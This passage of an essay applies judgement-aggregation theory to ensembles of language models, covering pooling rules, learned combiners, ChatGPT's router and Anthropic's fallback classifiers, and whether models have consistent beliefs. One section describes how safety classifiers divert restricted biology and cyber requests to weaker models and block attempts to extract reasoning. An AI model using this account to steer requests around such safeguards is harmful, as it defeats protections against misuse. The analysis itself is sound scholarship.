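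Averaging whole answers would keep "full credit" at about 1%. Geometric pooling would not help, even with whole answers, because it gives all four combinations the same probability, including "full credit", which matches half of each model's preferred answer.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pooling probabilities token by token with pooling them over whole strings. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who fit both. The token-level method favoured vague completions such as "a great guy", because words like "a" are likely to follow either opening. The whole-string method favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same completions with the opening "My favorite physicist and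 author is". These scores correlated at 0.96 with those from the whole-string method but only at 0.09 with those from the token-level method.

Scoring every possible string isn't feasible, so Chan and colleagues approximate the whole-string pool by developing many partial answers in parallel and favouring the promising ones. In their tests, rules based on agreement, such as multiplication, did better than averaging.

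Averaging causes another distortion when the models divide words into tokens differently, because it can spread the probability of one word over several fragments. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes how to correct this by moving the probability to the fragments' shared beginning or by using a geometric average. These details affect which sentence the system produces, but we would not call them its opinions.

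### Pooling beliefs and goals together

To act on probabilities without a threshold, an agent also needs values. In standard decision theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its *utility*, and chooses the act with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. A group could pool its members' probabilities and utilities separately and then choose this way. The group would then have a coherent set of beliefs and goals, which is much of what the agent view requires.

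Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a limit on this plan in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief all members share, and that it never chooses an option when another would suit the members better. The only rules for combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the same member's beliefs. Mongin (1995) proved a related theorem about a group that follows the same axioms of rational choice as its members and respects their unanimous preferences. If the members differ enough, the group must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one member. Under a stronger version of the unanimity condition, no rule meets all the requirements.

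*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen who agree to a duel to the death, though either can back down. The utilities below come from the paper. Suppose each man is 90% sure of winning.

| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins | Probability that the first man wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.9 |
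| Second man | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |

Each man expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel and 0 from staying at home, so both want to fight. An agent with the average beliefs and utilities expects −2 from the duel and refuses. Changing the rule for pooling beliefs makes no difference, because the average utility is −2 whoever wins.

The conflict can also arise with less lopsided stakes. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, adapts an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which Alice and Bob both prefer option y to option x. Alice's expected utility is 5.0 for y and 4.4 for x, and Bob's is 6.9 for y and 4.1 for x. But averaging their probabilities and utilities ranks x above y, with expected utilities of 6 and 4.45.

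An ensemble of two models with these beliefs and goals would fight if it followed the models' recommendations, but would not fight if it first merged their forecasts and goals. The premise-based procedure does the same when it pays a refund that every model would refuse. In both cases, the system combines the models' reasons and ignores their agreement on the result.

### Whether the group should respect such agreement

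Mongin calls agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons *spurious unanimity*. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect trade to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect a little more convenience, with that way of life left intact. Mongin argues that because these reasons contradict each other, the shared preference gives an outside funder no reason for or against building the bridge.

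Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to respect unanimity only where its members agree on the probabilities involved. The impossibility then disappears, and the group's beliefs and utilities must each be a linear combination of the members'. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose proposal Metschl describes, would respect a shared preference only if each member would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. The preference for the duel fails this test because neither man would fight if he expected to lose. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* restricts unanimity to beliefs that the society can consider reasonable, which also leads to averaging beliefs and utilities separately.

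Metschl is less comfortable with setting unanimity aside, because the members may insist on their choice even after they learn that their reasons conflict. He also notes that a society can have its own view of duelling, whereas in Raiffa's example a decision maker who relies on a panel of experts has no opinion apart from theirs. An ensemble resembles the panel, so if its output goes against what all its models recommend, the justification has to come from the pooling rule that someone chose.

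In the duel, the refusal is easy to defend because the two men cannot both be 90% likely to win. But problems can arise even when members agree about the facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when members' beliefs are ranges of probabilities, a related unanimity principle can conflict with respecting their tastes, even if they all share the same range.

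Lee and colleagues treat a model's output probabilities as both its beliefs and its goals. They measure a model's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome, because training maximises the same quantity, and ask when joining a pool raises every member's expected welfare. Linear pooling never does. Geometric pooling sometimes does, but only when there are three or more possible outcomes. Suppose one model gives "exchange" 80%, "refund" 19% and "credit" 1%, and another gives them 80%, 1% and 19%. A geometric pool with equal weights gives "exchange" about 90% and raises each model's expected welfare from −0.54 to −0.51. Linear pooling lowers it to −0.81.

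On this account, components can form a composite agent that all of them have reason to join. They have that reason only to the extent that the account's measure captures a benefit to them. Training pushes a model towards higher log scores, but it does not follow that a trained model benefits when the pool's output suits it.

### What a learned combination does

Developers can also let a program learn the weights from past results. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probability of each of 254 yes-or-no statements from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Douven compared four fixed rules (the arithmetic mean, the median, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean) with two learned ones, a small neural network and a logistic regression.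 The logistic regression gives each model a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

The learned rules were trained on 160 older questions. The test used 94 questions settled after September 1, 2025, which is later than any model's training data. The table shows the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives the chance that a true statement received a higher probability than a false one.

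| Method | Brier score | On the right side of 0.5 | True ranked above false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 | 51% | 50% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 61% | 66% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57% | 63% |

The other fixed rules scored worse than the arithmetic mean. Both learned rules beat every individual model, but answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the neural network and nearly as good as the regression. Human bettors did much better. On the initial set of 208 questions, market prices from August 2025 scored 0.132, while the models' arithmetic mean scored 0.266.

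Douven found that the size of a model's weight in the regression had almost no relation to the model's accuracy, but tended to be larger when its errors were less like those of the other models. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the group's forecast. Dietrich and List note that one would not normally want a pooling rule to have such a negative dependence.

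A search for short formulas that imitate the neural network found one that subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function. This formula scored 0.243 on the test questions. If both models assign a statement a 95% probability of being true, the formula returns 0.5, which neither model would give. Its output always lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

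Douven takes the formula's success as strong evidence that the models' errors complement one another. Much of that success may come from caution, since a rule that stays near 0.5 avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. But caution can't explain the last column of the table, because moving all the forecasts closer to 0.5 doesn't change their order. The learned rules seem to have extracted some information that the arithmetic mean lost, although 94 questions are too few to say how much.

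Douven argues that the pattern of errors the weights track exists only in the ensemble as a whole, not in any individual member. That is true of the 15 language models. But the regression is also a learned model, and its weights encode what it learned about that pattern. If the regression counts as a component, then one component does encode the rule for combining the forecasts, although it could not make a forecast without the language models.

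## Routers, fallback models and filters

Douven's regression uses the same weights for every question, whereas a router changes them from one question to the next. Let gᵢ(x) be the weight that the router gives to model i on the input x, and let Pᵢ(y | x) be the probability that model i would answer y. The system's behavioural policy is then

P(y | x) = g₁(x)P₁(y | x) + … + gₙ(x)Pₙ(y | x).

The part of the system that sets these weights is called the *gate*. If the weights didn't depend on x, the formula would describe linear pooling. In a router, the gate gives one model a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so a single model writes the answer.

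A router can give a system a policy that none of its models has, even though each answer comes from one of them. Suppose the router sends some questions to Model A and the rest to Model B. If the models disagree about at least one question in each group, the system's policy differs from A's on a question sent to B and from B's on a question sent to A. Two models with different training will probably disagree that much, so routing can produce such a policy as easily as voting can, and the policy is equally weak evidence that the system has a view of its own.

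### When a rule and a case go to different models

Suppose the refund desk replaces its voters with a router and two models. The router sends general questions to a small, cheap model and messages about a particular purchase to a large one. A customer asks whether the shop ever refunds opened items. The next day, in a new conversation, the same customer asks for a refund on a kettle that was already cracked when they opened the box.

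| | Does the shop ever refund opened items? | Will it refund the cracked kettle? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | no | no |
| Large model | yes, if they are faulty | yes |
| System | no | yes |

The desk states that it never refunds opened items and then refunds one. Each model is consistent on its own, because the small model would have refused the refund and the large one would have mentioned the exception when stating the policy.

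Majority voting cannot produce this contradiction, because any two majorities share a member, and that member would have to accept both propositions. A router can produce it with just two conflicting propositions, because it may send the two questions to different models. It can even give contradictory answers about a single proposition if rewording the question sends it to the other model.

If both questions came up in one conversation, the large model could read the small model's reply and either stick to it or correct it. In a new conversation, it can do neither unless the system keeps a record of what it has told the customer.

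### Experts who each have the last word

A router selects one model to decide each question without using the others, so it does not combine judgements. Committees do something similar when they let specialists decide questions in their own subjects. Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that this practice can conflict with respect for unanimous opinion.

In one example, half the members of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold (a). The other half are experts on whether there will be global warming if emissions exceed it (a → b).

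| | a | a → b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on a | yes | no | no |
| Experts on a → b | no | yes | no |

If each half decides its own question, the committee accepts a and a → b, which together imply b. But every member rejects b, so the committee has to overrule either some of its experts or all of its members. The refund desk 
faces a similar choice when its findings support a payment that every model would refuse.

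The theorem covers any *connected* agenda. An agenda is connected if, for any two propositions p and q on it, one can choose p or its negation, and q or its negation, so that some set Y of further propositions is compatible with each choice but not with both together. In the climate example, Y contains only "there will be no global warming". On a connected agenda, no rule that works for every combination of complete and consistent judgement sets can always do all three of these things: return a consistent result, give two members the last word on at least one question each, and accept whatever all members accept.

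To prove this, suppose one member has the last word on p and another on q, with either proposition negated if necessary so that the two conflict given Y. The first member accepts p and Y, the second accepts q and Y, and everyone else accepts Y with either p or q. Each member's judgements are consistent. But the group must accept p and q because the members with the last word on them do, and Y because everybody does, so its judgements are inconsistent. The result also holds if subgroups have the last word, which would cover a router that chooses between ensembles.

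The paradox is named after a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen about personal freedom. Dietrich and List adapt his story of two men, Lewd and Prude, and a scandalous novel. Lewd wants to read it and Prude does not, but both want Prude to read it if Lewd does. If society lets each man decide for himself, Lewd will read the novel and Prude will not, so society cannot also respect the wish they share.

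A router always respects unanimity on a single question, because whichever model it picks gives the unanimous answer. But the system's answers to different questions can be inconsistent. If the committee's two halves were models behind a router, the system would accept a, accept a → b and reject b, whichever model received the question about b.

Dietrich and List describe several conditions under which the conflict disappears. One is that some member *defers*, meaning that it adopts the other members' judgements on the questions where they have the last word. The group can then adopt that member's whole judgement set, which already contains the experts' verdicts. A model that reads and accepts the other models' earlier answers would defer in this sense. The conflict also disappears if some member takes no view that could clash with the experts, but general-purpose language models usually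 answer questions outside their assigned area too.

The conflict also disappears if different experts' questions have no bearing on one another, even when combined with other questions on the agenda. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on a separate island, and think it is rare in practice. A router that divides questions by subject comes closer to meeting this condition than one that divides them by difficulty, because a rule and a case that falls under it usually concern the same subject but may differ in difficulty.

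When the rights rest on expertise, the choice of which principle to give up is partly factual. Dietrich and List note that the better procedure is the one that finds the truth more often, and that this depends on how competent the experts and the others are. A developer could measure the competence of a set of models more easily than a committee could measure its members' competence.

### Experts inside a single network

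Many large language models are themselves *mixture-of-experts* networks. In some of their layers, a gate sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks (experts) and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The formula looks like the router's, but the experts' outputs are lists of numbers that the next layer processes. Developers normally train the experts and the gate together, as parts of one model.

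An expert of this kind gives no answers of its own about refunds and can't be run alone at a refund desk, so it has no judgement set for a gate to preserve or override. None of these experts would state or follow the network's policy alone, but the same is true of any other fragment of a network. The question about components is interesting only for models that could do the job by themselves, like the two at the refund desk.

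### The router in ChatGPT

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* presented it as "one unified system". According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over, so ChatGPT's answers could come from any of four models.

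The router selected a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it required, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users could therefore change which model answered by changing their wording. Because of the usage limits, x in the formula also has to include how much someone had already used the service. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and which answers were correct, so the system's policy could change while the models that wrote its answers stayed the same.

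Users complained within days, according to Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025), and OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the automatic choice between fast and slow models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI ended automatic choice for users of the free and Go plans in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company made it an optional setting for paying users in March 2026 and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans in September.

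The system card announced a plan to merge the models into one, and OpenAI has partly done so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a single model, GPT-6 Sol, that covers four levels of effort from "Instant" to "Extra High", and the user picks the level. The setting for automatic extra thinking remains in business workspaces.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional messages to a model meant to handle them with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch applies to single messages and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users would notice the switch only if they asked. According to its September 2026 release notes, ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

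The user's subscription and its limits also determine which model answers as ChatGPT. According to the notes for October 2026, the more expensive plans use GPT-6 Sol, and the free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna. In July, OpenAI introduced a smaller model, not listed in the model menu, that took over when users reached certain limits.

### Anthropic's fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that hand some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 takes over on biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 on offensive cybersecurity.

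Opus 5.5 has a similar gate, which also sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If both gates flag a customer's question about toxins, Opus 5 would therefore normally answer it whether the customer had chosen Fable 5, Opus 5.5 or Opus 5 itself.

Anthropic tells users more about these switches than OpenAI does about its own. It shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

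The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Someone who asks a flagged question about viruses and then asks for a recipe gets both answers from an Opus model, but would have gotten the recipe from Fable 5 if they had asked for it first.

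Developers who build products on these models have to enable the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier interrupts a reply already appearing on the screen, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text, and a marker in the data shows where the models switch. Two models can therefore contribute to a single reply, as they could when a system averaged its models word by word. The fallback model receives the first model's text but not the reasoning behind it.

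Some classifiers act as plain filters. If a user tries to make Opus 5.5 reproduce its internal reasoning, the system blocks the request without passing it to another model. In the formula, a filter is a router in which one of the "models" always refuses. The developer's program receives an empty message with a category and a short explanation. No model writes a reply, though the model behind the filter might have answered the request.

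### How much the choice of model matters

OpenAI has published one direct comparison between models that served different ChatGPT users. In August 2026, it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default on the free and Go plans, while Plus and Pro users could use GPT-5.6 Sol. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* compares both with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. The share of answers that contained a factual error was about 62% lower for Luna and 68% lower for Sol. Such answers were therefore almost a fifth more common with Luna than with Sol (38% against 32% of the old rate).

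This is a difference in accuracy, which can arise even when two models follow the same rule. Evidence about rules is harder to find. Mittal's four models rarely described the same type of rule for a given category of harmful request, so a system that switched among them would often state a different type of rule depending on which model answered. But those models came from different companies, and models that one company trains towards the same goals probably differ less. OpenAI says it has tried to make the tone and behaviour of its fast and slow modes more alike.

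Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 is less able than the stronger model to help someone with bad intentions. Opus 5 need not hold anything back beyond what its own safeguards require. The system gives limited help with dangerous biology because the gate keeps these requests away from the stronger model and the weaker model can't do much harm with them. Someone who tested each model separately might find no such limit in either.

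Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as having the same capabilities as Mythos 5, which is available only to approved customers. If the safeguards are the main difference between them, comparing their answers to the same biology questions would show the effect of the gate. Testers can also study the fallback directly by running Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback in Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

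### Where the policy sits

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Turley said that routing was meant "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec". If every model followed the Model Spec equally well, OpenAI would have little reason to move a sensitive message from one model to another. The Model Spec sets the policy for the whole system, and the router compensates for differences in how well the models follow it.

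A policy can also reach the models through training or prompts. If training works equally well on every model, each one follows the policy when run alone, and the system's policy is the one its models share. But a system can combine older and newer models. A conversation that moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, for example, moves to a model that Anthropic trained earlier, perhaps with somewhat different aims. Prompts are easier to keep the same. At the refund desk, the shop could tell both models that it refunds opened items only if they are faulty. Both models could then state the policy, and the conflict over the kettle would not arise as long as the small model followed the instruction.

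Some policies exist only in the part of the system that decides which model answers. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the classifier that decides which biology requests count as restricted for Fable 5. Such an update changes which questions Fable 5 answers and which go to the fallback model, without altering either model. The classifier encodes what counts as restricted, but it does not answer questions, and a separate routing rule determines which model takes over. Whether the classifier counts as a component matters less here than it did for the critic and the writer, because even a classifier that encoded the whole division of labour between the models would not contain their answers.

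A router or filter may also follow a policy that nobody has put into words. Anthropic's help pages state the main routing rules, although the company does not publish the full routing for each model on its developer platform. GPT-5's router learned how to divide questions between models from users' behaviour and measurements of correctness. OpenAI could describe what the router took into account but may not have been able to state the rule the router followed.

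### Whether the developer or the system holds it

Anthropic's fallback fits the developer view well. The company chose the restricted subjects and the replacement models, and it gives the reasons, such as the catastrophic harm that misuse in biology could cause. One category covers requests that could help build competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. This restriction is hard to attribute to Fable 5 or Opus 5, because neither has competitors in the relevant sense.

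The developer view fits a learned router less well. OpenAI chose the goals and the training signals, but no employee decided which questions counted as hard. The resulting division could surprise the people who built the router, just as the shop's staff might never have had the two-condition rule in mind. This gives some reason to attribute the behavioural policy to the deployed system, since no person or model adopted it.

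Endorsement requires more. The GPT-5 router corrected itself towards answers that users preferred and that proved correct, but it had no stated rule to check its choices against. Anthropic's system comes closer in one respect, because it announces each switch and acts on a published rule. But when a classifier flags a harmless question, the correction comes from outside the system, through user feedback and adjustments by Anthropic's staff.

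The system also has difficulty giving reasons for what it has said. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 and a customer then asks about a sentence Fable 5 had written, the model that took over has to work out a justification from the text alone. It might find a good one, but it has no access to Fable 5's grounds for the sentence.

A defender of the system view could answer that the system also includes the staff who read the feedback. This larger system does state its policy, give reasons for it and correct departures from it. But it is a company that uses several models, and French or List could already call such a company an agent, whatever is true of the models.

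## Whether one model has a set of judgements to contribute

The tables of votes so far record each model as accepting some propositions and rejecting others. A company's staff bring such opinions to a meeting, but a language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and it might reply differently if the prompt were reworded or repeated. If it does, the system may have no definite judgements to combine.

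### What the theory assumes about each member

Aggregation theory assumes that each member

- has a definite answer to every question on the agenda,
- gives answers that are consistent with one another,
- gives the same answer however someone words the question,
- reports its answers sincerely, and
- has those answers before the vote.

The impossibility theorems survive when some members fall short of this. What suffers are the procedures that avoid the problem with ideal members.

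Suppose a model may answer "cannot say". Model A accepts that the shop never refunds opened items but gives no answer about faulty ones. Model B accepts that the shop refunds opened items if they are faulty but gives no answer about the general rule. Model C answers neither question. If the desk counts only the votes cast, both propositions win by one vote to none, although they contradict each other. This can't happen if each model at least accepts what follows from its other answers, which A and B fail to do. Requiring a majority of all three models also prevents the contradiction, but it leaves the desk with no answer to either question.

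Letting the group abstain as well does not help much. In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (2008), Dietrich and List require only that the group accept whatever follows from its other judgements. Under certain conditions, the only rules that decide each proposition separately are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition when every member of a fixed subset accepts it. If the subset is the whole group, this is the unanimity rule that left the court without findings in the contract case.

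Inconsistent models undermine a different set of guarantees. A vote between "approve" and "refuse" is safe only because no consistent model accepts both. An ensemble whose models line up from strict to lenient is consistent only if the middle one is, and a dictatorship has the same contradictions as its dictator. The premise-based procedure and distance-based rules still work at the refund desk, because neither relies on consistent models. As the models become less consistent, developers' code has to provide more of the system's consistency.

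If answers change with wording, even a majority vote on a single question is unreliable, although such votes pose no problem in the theory. Suppose two of the three models accept that the packaging is "intact" but deny that it is "undamaged". Whoever writes the form can then choose the verdict by choosing the word. Putting both wordings on the agenda doesn't solve this, because those two models would then give inconsistent judgements.

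The theorems apply to whatever the members report, so they hold for insincere votes too, but the result may then no longer reflect what the members think. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove an impossibility theorem similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which only a dictatorial voting rule is immune to strategic voting when there are three or more possible winners. They also find that the premise-based procedure is more open to manipulation than a vote on the conclusion, and is immune only if members care about the reasons. If members care only about the outcome, the two procedures are strategically equivalent. In the earlier refund case, for example, Model A could deny the receipt and get the refusal that a direct vote would have produced.

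The last assumption is that each model has its judgements before the vote. If a model forms a judgement only when it receives the question, the format and order of the vote help to create the opinions that the vote is meant to combine. One can still count the answers, but it is harder to say that the procedure overruled its members, because that requires them to have opinions independently of the procedure. List and Pettit's claim that a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members faces the same difficulty, unless a tendency to answer in a certain way counts as an attitude.

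### Whether language models have beliefs

On the *dispositional* view of belief, such a tendency can count as a belief. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires on this view and on almost all the others it considers. Some dispositionalists also require a disposition to have conscious experiences, which is much harder to establish for software.

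The *interpretationist* standard that Tollefsen applied to groups can also be applied to language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions whose answers all depended on the same unknown fact. Some questions required a probability, and others a decision or a bet at stated odds.

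Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, their model is

logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants estimated for that decision. The formula is restrictive on purpose, because with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any behaviour. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of question and fields that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants.

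This is the best behavioural evidence that language models have something like beliefs. The strongest models could read an unfamiliar bet and roughly work out which cut-off the odds implied. A credit-scoring formula with 16 cut-off points could not do this, although it would also fit the equation, and nobody thinks such a formula has beliefs. The resemblance to a formula matters less here than the experiment's narrow scope, since all 16 questions concern the same fact. The experiment shows that a model's answers about p are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that its answers about p, "if p then q" and q are consistent.

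Other philosophers look for belief inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because a model could encode a truth that has no effect on what it writes.

Models may represent the world without believing anything, and this is the strongest case against attributing beliefs to them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining also represents things, but only belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A model trained purely to continue text does well when it writes what is likely to come next, which in a detective story may be a false accusation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's apparent beliefs change easily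 with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It may then be hard to tell whether a voter at the refund desk judges that the packaging is damaged or is playing a strict inspector.

Later training that rewards correct answers weakens this argument, since it holds the model's answers to a standard closer to truth, but it does not remove the problem of role-play. Much of aggregation theory applies whether or not a model has judgements of its own. The discursive dilemma, for example, requires only votes, which could be decided by coin tosses. The dispute does matter for accounts such as Lackey's, on which a group can believe something only if enough of its members do.

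### A model trained on authors who disagree

A model's inconsistencies might themselves come from aggregation. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested this idea early, on small models and an artificial language. The language had names for 200 items and two relations, "taller than" and "shorter than". They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the items and wrote only sentences that agreed with it, often as short arguments of the form "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, so a is taller than c".

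The groups also differed in how much of the ranking all authors shared, and in whether an author could compare any two players or only those fewer than about 50 places apart. This gave 24 kinds of group, with five groups of each kind. Betz and Richardson trained a separate T5 language model from scratch on the writings of each of the 120 groups. They tested what a model had come to accept by hiding the relation in a sentence and reading off the probability the model gave to "taller".

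They hypothesized that this probability would match the *vote ratio*, the share of authors who accept the sentence. Suppose three authors rank three players in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, from tallest to shortest. Two of the three hold that A is taller than B, two that B is taller than C, and two that C is taller than A. A model that matched the vote ratios would give each claim a probability of two thirds. If a probability above one half counts as acceptance, the model would accept all three claims, even though they can't all be true and no author accepts all of them.

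The models matched the vote ratios closely on comparisons that most authors could express, and less well on the others. Some models broke up to one in five of the transitivity constraints that Betz and Richardson checked. Models tended to break more of these constraints when their authors' vote ratios also broke more of them, with a correlation of 0.54.

This only partly supports the diagnosis. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation between models. It also compares totals, so it does not show that a model and its authors' votes are wrong about the same players. Betz and Richardson accept the diagnosis "for lack of an alternative explanation", but texts by authors who disagree may be harder to learn from, and a model that has learned less will make more mistakes of every kind.

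The measure can also count a violation where the probabilities are coherent. It counts one when three claims cannot all be true and the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. In the example with three authors, those two probabilities are two thirds each, so the measure counts a violation. But someone who didn't know which author to trust could coherently hold these probabilities.

A violation can also occur without any disagreement, because an author who says nothing about a sentence counts as half a vote for it. Suppose all authors agree that player 1 is taller than player 40, and 40 taller than 80, but none is allowed to compare players as far apart as 1 and 80. The first two claims score 1 each. "Player 1 is shorter than player 80" scores one half, although every author would deny it, so the two lowest scores add up to 1.5. Some violations in the vote ratios may therefore reflect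 what the authors left out.

Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own writing. At each of 600 steps, a model received sentences to which it assigned a high probability, wrote continuations of them, and trained on the result. Among models trained on 15 authors with varied opinions and a limited range of comparison, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' texts did not produce a comparable improvement. The models sometimes wrote sentences to which they had assigned a low probability, which suggests that they inferred these sentences from their other views and then revised the probabilities. This resembles Pettit's group that reconsiders a straw vote, except that a single model does all the reconsidering.

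*Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary by the research group DebateLab@KIT, presents the results as an explanation of why large language models contradict themselves, but the 2022 paper leaves open whether the results carry over to models trained on natural language.

### Member or group

If the diagnosis is even partly right, a single model can hold a position that none of the people who wrote its training texts held. Each voter at the refund desk would then be something like a court of writers, and the desk a court made up of those courts. The argument that an ensemble cannot hold a view that none of its components holds would also apply to such a model. Whether a model counts as a member or a group depends on the level of description we choose.

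The choice isn't arbitrary, though. Authors influence a model's attitudes without being parts of it, as List says designers do with an AI system. The voters at the refund desk, by contrast, take part in every decision. A developer can switch off one voter and see what changes, but removing an author's influence would generally mean retraining the model.

Researchers can also divide a single model's answers into smaller groups. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles made 21 pairs. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probability of each answer directly from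 the model's first token.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted the choices, in the weak sense that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5 to the violation ranked as worse. If a model had tossed a coin for each pair, the chance that any ranking would fit would have been about 0.24%, so the choices were far from random. But when Wasson and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.9 for every choice, only 8 sets passed.

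They then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. This gave four of the five models a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. This is the reverse of the discursive dilemma, in which consistent members form an inconsistent group. An evaluator who reported only the averages would credit these models with moral rankings that the averaging produced.

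### Logical consistency in current models

Newer models than Betz and Richardson's still contradict themselves, though how often depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. Some changed only the grammar, for example from active to passive voice. Others added a double negation, reversed the question, or replaced "if p then q" with the equivalent "if not q then not p". A model passed if it answered all five versions correctly.

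| Model | Original question correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every version of a question, it would pass about 95% of the time. It passed only 60% of the time because its mistakes were concentrated in certain reformulations. It stayed correct in 98.7% of cases when only the grammar changed, but in 72.4% when the question used the form "if not q then not p". A judgement aggregation agenda contains many such negations and conditionals, so the errors occur where an ensemble would most need consistency.

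High reasoning, a setting that lets the model work through a problem before it answers, helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations but caused a new problem. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, when a definite answer followed from the information given. Without these questions, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning would have passed 97.7% of the time. Models A and B made the same kind of error when they declined to draw an inference about faulty items, and the desk ended up with a contradiction.

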